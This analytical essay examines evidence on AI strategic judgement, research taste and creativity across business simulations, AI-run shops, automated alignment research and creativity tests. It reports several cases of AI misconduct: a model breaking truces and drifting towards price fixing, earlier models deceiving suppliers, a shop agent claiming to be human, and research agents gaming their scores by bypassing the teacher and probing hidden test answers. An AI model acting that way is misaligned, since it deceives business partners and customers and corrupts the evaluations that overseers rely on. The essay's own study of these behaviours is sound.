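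Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete at one location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with competitors and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It identified price fixing as a possible breach of American competition law but later moved towards similar arrangements.

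The simulation stops after a year, so the score leaves out some of the consequences of this behaviour. A real supplier might refuse to deal with the business again, and a competition authority might fine it. A model can therefore earn a higher balance through worse conduct and poor long-term judgement. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but showed none of their deceptive behaviour towards suppliers, and joined price cartels less often. Its lower balance alone does not show that it was a worse manager.

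Vending-Bench also requires less strategic judgement than the battery simulation. Someone has already chosen the business and the goal, and the agent can learn within days whether a price is too high. A good score suggests that a model could make recurring decisions within set limits, as a unit manager does on the third tier of the delegation ladder. It is weaker evidence that the model could judge when the business should move into something else.

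### AI agents in charge of real businesses

Real customers cause problems that a simulation can miss. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI agent called Claudius sell goods from a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

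A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal did worse. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A second AI agent acting as its chief executive did not prevent the losses. Reporters had manipulated the system into giving its stock away, so the trial mainly tested resistance to dishonest customers. A human shopkeeper would probably have resisted more easily, even without much strategic skill.

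In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of $100,000 and made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Luna hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, and had to find someone at the last minute.

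The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, about half of which goes to the $7,500 monthly rent. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that described a shop with no customers, still losing money fast.

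Luna also had trouble keeping to its own decisions. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many managers would have done so much sooner. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and acted only after someone reminded it. A company cannot carry out a five-year plan if its manager forgets it.

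PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong business at a Stockholm café two weeks after an AI agent called Mona took charge, but two weeks is a short time, and some customers may have come because of the novelty.

None of these businesses was compared with a human-run business that had the same rent and budget. Many small shops lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs' founders told reporters that they did not expect the San Francisco shop to make much. The losses are therefore weak evidence that AI is a worse shopkeeper than people. The forgotten shifts and policies are better evidence, because a competent manager would rarely make those mistakes.

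### War games and bargaining games

Governments and companies also have to anticipate rivals trying to outwit them, which the battery simulation barely tests. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini a series of strategy scenarios and had them respond to one another's moves. He describes a distinctive style in which agents made dozens of moves a day to look for an advantage. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get drawn into exchanges that moved towards conflict.

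This evidence shows how the models play but not how well. Rapid probing could be an excellent strategy against a slow opponent or a disastrous one against a nuclear power. Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, and he did not compare the models with human experts. To measure quality, researchers would have to give the models and the experts the same scenario and agree beforehand on what counts as a good outcome, which is difficult when avoiding a war is worth more than winning a small advantage.

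Games with a clear winner avoid that difficulty. *SLS-Bench v1*, a small independent project, uses So Long Sucker, a game of bargaining and betrayal. Google's Gemini 3 won 70% of the longer games against other AI models but only 3.7% against people. Its false alliances fooled the other models but failed completely with human players. Alibaba's Qwen3, which played more quietly, won 50% against AI and 9.4% against people.

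The project does not describe the human players who beat the models as experts, so the human standard may have been low. The result also depends on the length of the game. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS won 67% of the shortest games and 20% of the longest, while Gemini 3 did well only in the long ones. A company that chose a negotiating system by its record against other AI systems could easily pick one that does badly against people. Tests in which models play only one another, such as Vending-Bench Arena, also don't measure how well a model does against people.

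### Whether gains in coding and science carry over

In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra reviews her predictions for AI progress in 2026 across several kinds of work. For each kind, she had named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, she reports, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check.

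Planning events was only roughly on track. The easier task was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. Cotra found no documented case and called the result unclear, since an agent might manage it if someone put more into the set-up than a party is worth. The harder task was to organise a typical wedding with 100 guests. She thought AI was very far from managing this, and expected weaknesses in "reliability and judgment" to "really bite hard" in a real project of that size.

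Reliability alone could explain much of the difficulty. If planning a wedding took 200 steps and an agent got each one right 99% of the time, it would have only a 13% chance of making no mistakes. At 99.9%, the chance would be 82%. Human planners make mistakes too, but they usually know which ones matter, such as booking the venue for the wrong day rather than misspelling a name on a place card. An agent with good judgement could succeed with lower reliability by checking the few steps where a mistake would ruin the wedding.

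Cotra's evidence that AI cannot yet plan a wedding from start to finish is that she would have heard about the first case, given how much money there is in offering the service. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because couples may not want to hand over their wedding even to a capable system, for the same reasons that boards hesitate to delegate.

Her review also covers video games, where performance is easier to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months of play, and Claude Fable 5 finished the similar Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours. Agents did much worse at Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which early choices limit what the player can do later. With software designed for the game, they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra thought a top player with 50 hours of practice would do far better.

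Allen and McDonald give the most direct evidence that gains on other benchmarks may not carry over. Until early 2025, scores in the battery simulation rose along with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After that, the most advanced models' simulation scores fell while their GPQA scores kept rising. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may have improved models for coding, chat and science in ways that made them worse at handling uncertainty.

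A simpler explanation is that the newer models treated profit as the goal when they weren't given one. This would fit their high profits, the better results of newer models when the prompt stated a goal, and GPT-5.2's first place in the version without dismissals. It would also fit Vending-Bench 2, where the goal is a sum of money and OpenAI's latest models earn about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The venture tournament also had a clear goal, and models with stronger general abilities tended to forecast better in it.

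However, the link is loose even when the goal is clear, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than earlier Claude models. Deciding what a company should aim for is also part of strategic judgement, so a model that assumes the goal is profit has a weakness, even if one more sentence in the prompt would reduce it.

The hospital-bed firm could therefore reasonably expect next year's model to be better at setting discounts on rented beds, where the goal is clear and results arrive within weeks. It has much less reason to expect the model to be better at deciding how long to keep renting out beds at a loss.

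## Whether AI can choose which research is worth doing

A research director often has to decide how long to persist with something that isn't working, as the hospital-bed firm would with a loss-making rental business. AI developers usually learn sooner than a board whether they were right, and they keep detailed records, so they have been able to test a system's judgement about which direction to take more closely than a board could. In most of these tests, people still chose the problem and the system chose only how to approach it.

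### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June 2026 essay reports a test of the smallest such choice, which is what to do next in an investigation already under way. The company took records from January to March 2026 of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

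Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. The figure was 55% for Opus 4.6, 59% for Opus 4.7 and, in April 2026, 64% for Mythos Preview. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but the steady rise suggests a real improvement.

The test covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If two researchers were equally good, each would usually look better at the points where the other had made a mistake. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like, and uses the human choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

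In a footnote, Anthropic reports repeating the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, to check whether the judge was biased. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour whatever Claude proposes.

The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do across a whole project. Suppose that a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, and that the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview. The model would then make the better choice in this share of all decisions:

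0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If one decision in five were a detour, the model would do better than the researcher 29% of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. But many real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, and Anthropic gives no results for those.

The judge also had information about the outcome of only the researcher's choice, because nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a longer detour. In practice, a researcher who suspects an investigation has gone off course would do well to ask a recent model for another idea, but would probably give up many good ideas of their own by following its advice at every step.

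### Choosing an approach to a set problem

Claude can already far outperform people when the goal and the way of scoring it are both fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task leaves little doubt about which direction is worth pursuing, because each change can be judged by whether it saves time.

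Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project that left much more open. The agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

*PGR* = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

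Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

This comparison favours the agents in several ways. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, so some of their success may have come from keeping lucky results.

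Tests on other kinds of problems suggest that much of the gain was real. The agents' best method, developed on conversations, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. But a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, produced no significant improvement.

According to Anthropic's summary, this trial used the agents' most effective method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the method used as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the most effective method may never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they set the trial up poorly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the agents' ideas cannot transfer, though they do think those ideas tend to exploit features of particular models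 and datasets.

People had more influence on the direction of the work than the headline result suggests. Besides choosing the problem and how to score it, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data received. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Nine copies of one model tend to choose the same ideas, just as repeated runs of one model in the venture tournament made the same mistakes.

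More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed workflow, the agents rushed untested ideas into full experiments, whereas without one they first ran a small test of the assumption behind an idea. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents apparently succeeded more by revising their ideas as results came in than by picking good ones at the start.

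### Whether volume can replace taste

Anthropic suggests that trying enough ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. Suppose one in ten ideas from a researcher with good taste succeeds, compared with one in fifty from an agent. A researcher with time to try ten ideas has a 65% chance of at least one success, while an agent that tries 150 has a 95% chance. Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which suggests that human taste was not a very high standard on this problem.

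However, volume helps only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. When a score is flawed, more attempts also give agents more chances to exploit it.

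In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with a larger group of researchers. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing methods and testing them. In each attempt, they trained a model for about half an hour and then saw its score.

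The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Each figure is a geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, so a method had to help on all of them. One that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

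Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and AI, because the researchers never saw results or revised their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison also depends heavily on whether the agents are measured against the average human idea or the best one. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, against 85% for the agents. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed around two-thirds of the gap without any feedback.

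Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to set a direction. The agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs did about equally well. Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

The agents still relied on human judgement, though, because both groups had read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single trial on that behaviour, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. The comparison between the two groups therefore shows that one more researcher's idea added little to what the agents could already read, but not that they could have found a good direction in a field where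 nobody had published one.

The result also differs from the April project, where varied starting points helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model and began with a literature review, and either change might explain the difference. The problems may also have been easier to make progress on from a single direction.

Agents could produce more unusual ideas when told to. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a later audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. This is some evidence that AI can do more than repeat the most common approach, but it also shows that an unusual idea isn't necessarily a good one.

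The August methods transferred better than the one Anthropic tried in production in April, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The released version reached 72% after Anthropic's full training. But people again chose which behaviours to fix and how to measure them, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to score.

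### How much research AI directs at its developers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and results.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
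|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing to less than AL3 | Under 10% |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, so it rose very quickly. But "leads" is misleading, because a person still writes the prompt that says what to do. Only the description of AL5 includes choosing the problem, and Claude has not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured. The index is good evidence that people are handing over larger tasks, but weak evidence that Claude is choosing them.

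In September, OpenAI reported on the use of agents in its own laboratory over the previous six months. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions do not necessarily reflect bad decisions by the agents, since a researcher might have supplied a missing fact or changed their mind.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. That share probably understates the agents' influence, since a single sentence may be enough to abandon a project with thousands of lines of code. Still, Fortune describes OpenAI's planned automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which suggests that this ability is still to come.

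All of these figures are the developers' own measurements. Anthropic built its index from internal records that outsiders cannot check, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. A developer may also want to impress investors with its progress, or to avoid alarming regulators.

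*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The review notes that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used.

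More benchmarks would not necessarily solve this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. It proposes other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. This share could show that computers were replacing researchers' labour, but a laboratory could spend nearly all its money on computers and still have a few people choosing every project.

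### What outside tests have found

The closest independent test of open-ended AI research had weaker results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

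Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The judges had written their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been unusually strict or attached to their own approach. But they could notice weaknesses that an automatic score would miss, so their rejection is useful evidence alongside Anthropic's high scores. The agents struggled even though people had already found a question worth asking.

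MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the study as the second from CRUX, a Princeton project whose leaders include Narayanan and Kapoor. In the first, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Development took 45 minutes and accounted for $25 of that. CRUX prefers long, untidy tasks and close reading of an agent's records because, in its view, benchmarks can "both overstate and understate deployed capability". A research project lacks the app's clear finishing point, since it is finished only when other researchers find its result convincing.

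Older research shows that a proposal can look better than it is. In a 2024 study, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out ideas from these two sources. Reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, which removed the model's lead.

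The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. But it does show why a reviewer's opinion of a proposal is a poor measure of research taste. Investors' high ratings of AI-written business plans have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem with a 2026 Claude model, when many of its principled-sounding ideas failed in practice.

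A better test is to have a forecaster predict which idea will work before anyone runs the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers and tested whether forecasters could pick the one that had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On language research, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on past research results was right 64% of the time. Human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and OpenAI's o3 without such training also did no better than chance.

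That human score suggests a very low bar, but only for a narrow task. The ideas had already been good enough for someone to test and publish, and the experts judged pairs outside their own projects. Choosing between two training methods is easier to score than choosing between two fields of research. P-Zero Research's more recent preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in taste also covers tasks with verifiable answers.

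Predicting results will matter more as experiments become longer. The August agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train, so they had little need to predict which would work. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to require experiments lasting days, and propose training forecasters to select the ones worth running. Until someone tests agents under those conditions, it will be hard to know how much their performance depends on judgement about what to try rather than on running many quick experiments.

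### Whether research taste carries over to strategy

A system with excellent research taste might still not be a good strategist. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda argues that a strong research record is only weak evidence of good views about the wider consequences of AI. Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, finds that audiences often ask him about strategy and take his answers too seriously. He thinks that strategic thinking is difficult and requires different skills from research, but that people tend to conflate the two.

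If skill at research and skill at strategy are only weakly correlated, an outstanding researcher may be a much less outstanding strategist. With a correlation of 0.3 among researchers, for example, someone at the 99th percentile for research would be, on average, at about the 76th for strategy. A laboratory looking for its best strategist would therefore do better to test people on strategy directly. The 0.3 is only an assumption, because nobody has a good measure of strategic skill to compare with research records.

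Nanda's argument is about people, and it may not apply to AI in the same way. A researcher has only one career to learn from, while a developer can train a single model on both research and business decisions, which could make the link between the two skills stronger in AI. But people who are good at research usually have other abilities that help with strategy, such as knowing when a colleague is exaggerating. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven, so a model that is superb at research might lack some of these.

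Some of what the agents did well would be useful to a company. Before committing to an idea, they looked for a small test of the assumption behind it. At the hospital-bed firm, that would mean trying rentals with one hospital before buying a rental company. The agents also changed their approach when an experiment failed, which managers who are attached to a plan may find difficult.

Relying on a large number of experiments would be much less useful to a firm that had to test its plans through hospital trials. If one trial costs €200,000 and takes a year, 150 trials would cost €30 million, and running them all at once would reveal the firm's plans to every competitor. Competitors could then respond, whereas a small AI model does not change its behaviour to thwart the researcher training it.

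These differences also exist within research and within business. A laboratory deciding whether to spend ten years on a new kind of AI faces most of the same difficulties as the firm, because it can't run the programme 150 times either. A retailer testing web page designs can learn as quickly as the August agents did. Good taste in small experiments may therefore carry over more easily to a business with fast feedback than to the laboratory's own long-term plans.

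The need for that kind of judgement may grow as AI becomes better at research. Anthropic reports that its employees and their AI tools already produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to decide which to drop, and a laboratory might be tempted to leave that decision to a model that has just produced an impressive result, which would be the same mistake that Nanda's audiences make with him.

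## Whether AI makes better creative choices than people

Like Anthropic, film studios and publishers have far more ideas than they can pursue. Their decisions draw on three abilities: producing many ideas, turning one into an excellent work, and choosing the idea that deserves funding. Psychologists' creativity tests mostly measure the first.

### Business ideas from a crowd and from GPT-4

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of human and AI ideas for businesses that reuse or recycle materials. The human ideas came from 125 people who entered an online contest in 2023 with a top prize of $1,000. A researcher prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write two sets of rival entries. For the first set, the researcher sent the same request many times, each in a separate session. For the second, the researcher stayed in one session and asked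 after each answer for a different problem and a different solution.

Three hundred evaluators rated 234 of the entries from 1 to 5 without knowing each entry's source. Business Data Solutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the average scores.

| Measure | Human crowd | GPT-4, separate requests | GPT-4, told to differ |
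|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.51 | 3.23 | 3.47 |
| Strategic viability | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.32 |
| Environmental value | 3.62 | 3.76 | 3.83 |
| Financial value | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Overall quality | 3.29 | 3.35 | 3.46 |

The crowd's ideas were more novel and 7.9 percentage points more likely to get the top novelty rating. GPT-4's ideas did better on the other measures, but only those it produced when told to vary its ideas clearly beat the crowd's on overall quality. GPT-4's ideas cost $27 to produce, compared with $2,555 for the contest.

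The human standard was modest, since most entrants could expect only $10 for taking part. The evaluators had some relevant experience or knowledge, but they judged descriptions of businesses that nobody had built. Research proposals from a language model lost their early lead once people carried them out, and these business ideas might have lost theirs too.

### Originality tests with large samples

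Most of the largest comparisons use the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or a model lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* gives galaxy, velvet and hurricane as the kind of words a highly creative person might choose, and cat, dog and hamster as more ordinary choices. A computer scores the list by how similar the words are, where words used in similar contexts have a similarity near 1 and unrelated words are near 0:

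*score* = 100 × (1 − average similarity between pairs of words)

An average similarity of 0.2 therefore gives a score of 80.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on this test. Later studies with more people were less favourable to AI. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) compared answers from about 10,000 people with about 200,000 answers from language models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), both groups averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. The models' sample was larger, which would normally widen the range, so their narrower range is unlikely to be due to chance.

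*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several leading models scored higher than the average person. None matched the average score of the most creative half of people, and the most creative tenth scored higher still.

Another human sample gives a rough idea of what those groups score. The 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026) averaged 80.9, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top half would average about 86 and the top tenth about 92. The top tenth's true average is probably somewhat lower, because scores bunch together near the top of the range.

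Comparing a model with the average of the top half of people makes it look weaker than it is, because a model that beat three-quarters of people would still fall short of that average. On its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6 in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' test, higher than 72% of people. Each person in the top tenth also got there with a single list of words, so some were lucky and would do worse on a second attempt.

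The gap is larger for individual answers. In early 2025, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave 14 models a different test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects (*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, 2025). Every model's average score was higher than the average person's, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top tenth of people. At that rate, a firm would need about 250 independent answers for an even chance of getting one that good, and would then have to recognise it.

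Haase and colleagues found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. Zhuo and colleagues compared 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters and found that larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. They found the same pattern when the models wrote film plot summaries. Shrinking gains from size do not rule out gains from better training.

Listing unrelated words may also be a poor test of creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the test mainly measures novelty, but a creative idea must also suit its purpose. On a revised test that takes this into account, Nakajima and colleagues found that advanced models tended to give more appropriate but less novel answers, much as GPT-4 did in the business contest. They suspect that developers' efforts to make models more helpful contribute to this pattern.

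AI did much better on problems where usefulness matters. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with human teams on six applied problems. The AI teams used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 from 2025. Their creativity scores averaged 0.297 and the human teams' averaged 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AI team would beat a human team about 86% of the time. The AI teams also led among the best results. This is good evidence against a general human lead at the top, but it doesn't show that AI can beat the most creative individuals.

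### Why good ideas can be too alike

AI can give less varied answers to creative tasks than a group of people does. Ten people asked for a new use for a brick draw on different experiences, but ten separate requests to a model go to the same network, which has no record of its earlier answers and tends to produce the same likely words. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' test, GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. "Ocean" is a good choice in any one list, so the problem appears only when someone reads several. Shen and Uzzi's study also found less variety from AI, with 181 different words in a random draw of 1,000, compared with 577 when people had supplied them.

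Asking models from different companies now adds less variety than it once did. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance in meaning between different providers' answers, where 0 is identical. When the models were asked for unusual uses of objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

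Both declines appeared regardless of which model represented each provider, but the second is very small. The measure also doesn't account for quality, so some of the convergence could come from models converging on better answers. Overlapping training data and similar training goals are likely causes.

A small example shows what repetition costs. Suppose the hospital-bed firm collects ten ideas for a new service. Each has a 20% chance of being on the right theme and, if it is, a 25% chance of also getting the details right. An idea that gets both right is exceptional, so each has a 5% chance. If the ten ideas have unrelated themes, the chance that at least one is exceptional is:

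1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

If all ten share a theme, the chance is:

0.20 × (1 − 0.75^10) = 19%

The ideas in the two sets are equally good on average, and each set contains an average of 0.5 exceptional ideas. But the repetitive set contains about 2.5 exceptional ideas when its theme is right and none when it is wrong. The firm needs only one, so the extra ideas it gets when the theme is right don't make up for having none when the theme is wrong.

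Boussioux (2024), in *GenAI and Creative Problem Solving*, notes that a crowd's ideas vary more in quality, which makes an extreme result more likely. Suppose two sources both average 50 out of 100, with standard deviations of 15 and 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the first source produces an idea above 80 about 2.3% of the time, and the second about 0.13%. A firm looking for one outstanding idea might therefore prefer the crowd, even though it would also have to read more bad ones.

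The simplest remedy for sameness is to ask the model for something different each time. In the business contest, this closed most of the novelty gap between GPT-4 and the crowd and raised the quality of GPT-4's ideas. Another remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random. This gave GPT-4 higher scores and less repetition in the word test, but Neuroscience News reports a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which higher temperatures quickly led to gibberish. Patel and colleagues cite research suggesting that prompting alone cannot prevent sameness.

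Adding a person does not necessarily restore the variety either. In an experiment that Patel and colleagues describe, writers who could see AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers rated as better and more creative, but the stories were more alike. Shen and Uzzi suggest having people come up with the first ideas and then asking AI to improve them, which should at least keep the starting points different.

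### Blind comparisons of finished writing

Variety matters less once a publisher has chosen a project and needs someone to write it well. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, using the same sample passages, style notes and description of what should happen.

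Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

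| Readers | Prompted AI: quality | Prompted AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI passages for quality. Once the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages. Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had made the passages recognizable as AI writing. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

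The AI was compared with strong writers, several of whom have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. But they were imitating other authors for $75 a passage, which may not bring out their best work. The fine-tuned models also produced only 30 passages, one for each author imitated. Still, readers preferred the quality of the AI's passage more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky passages cannot explain the result.

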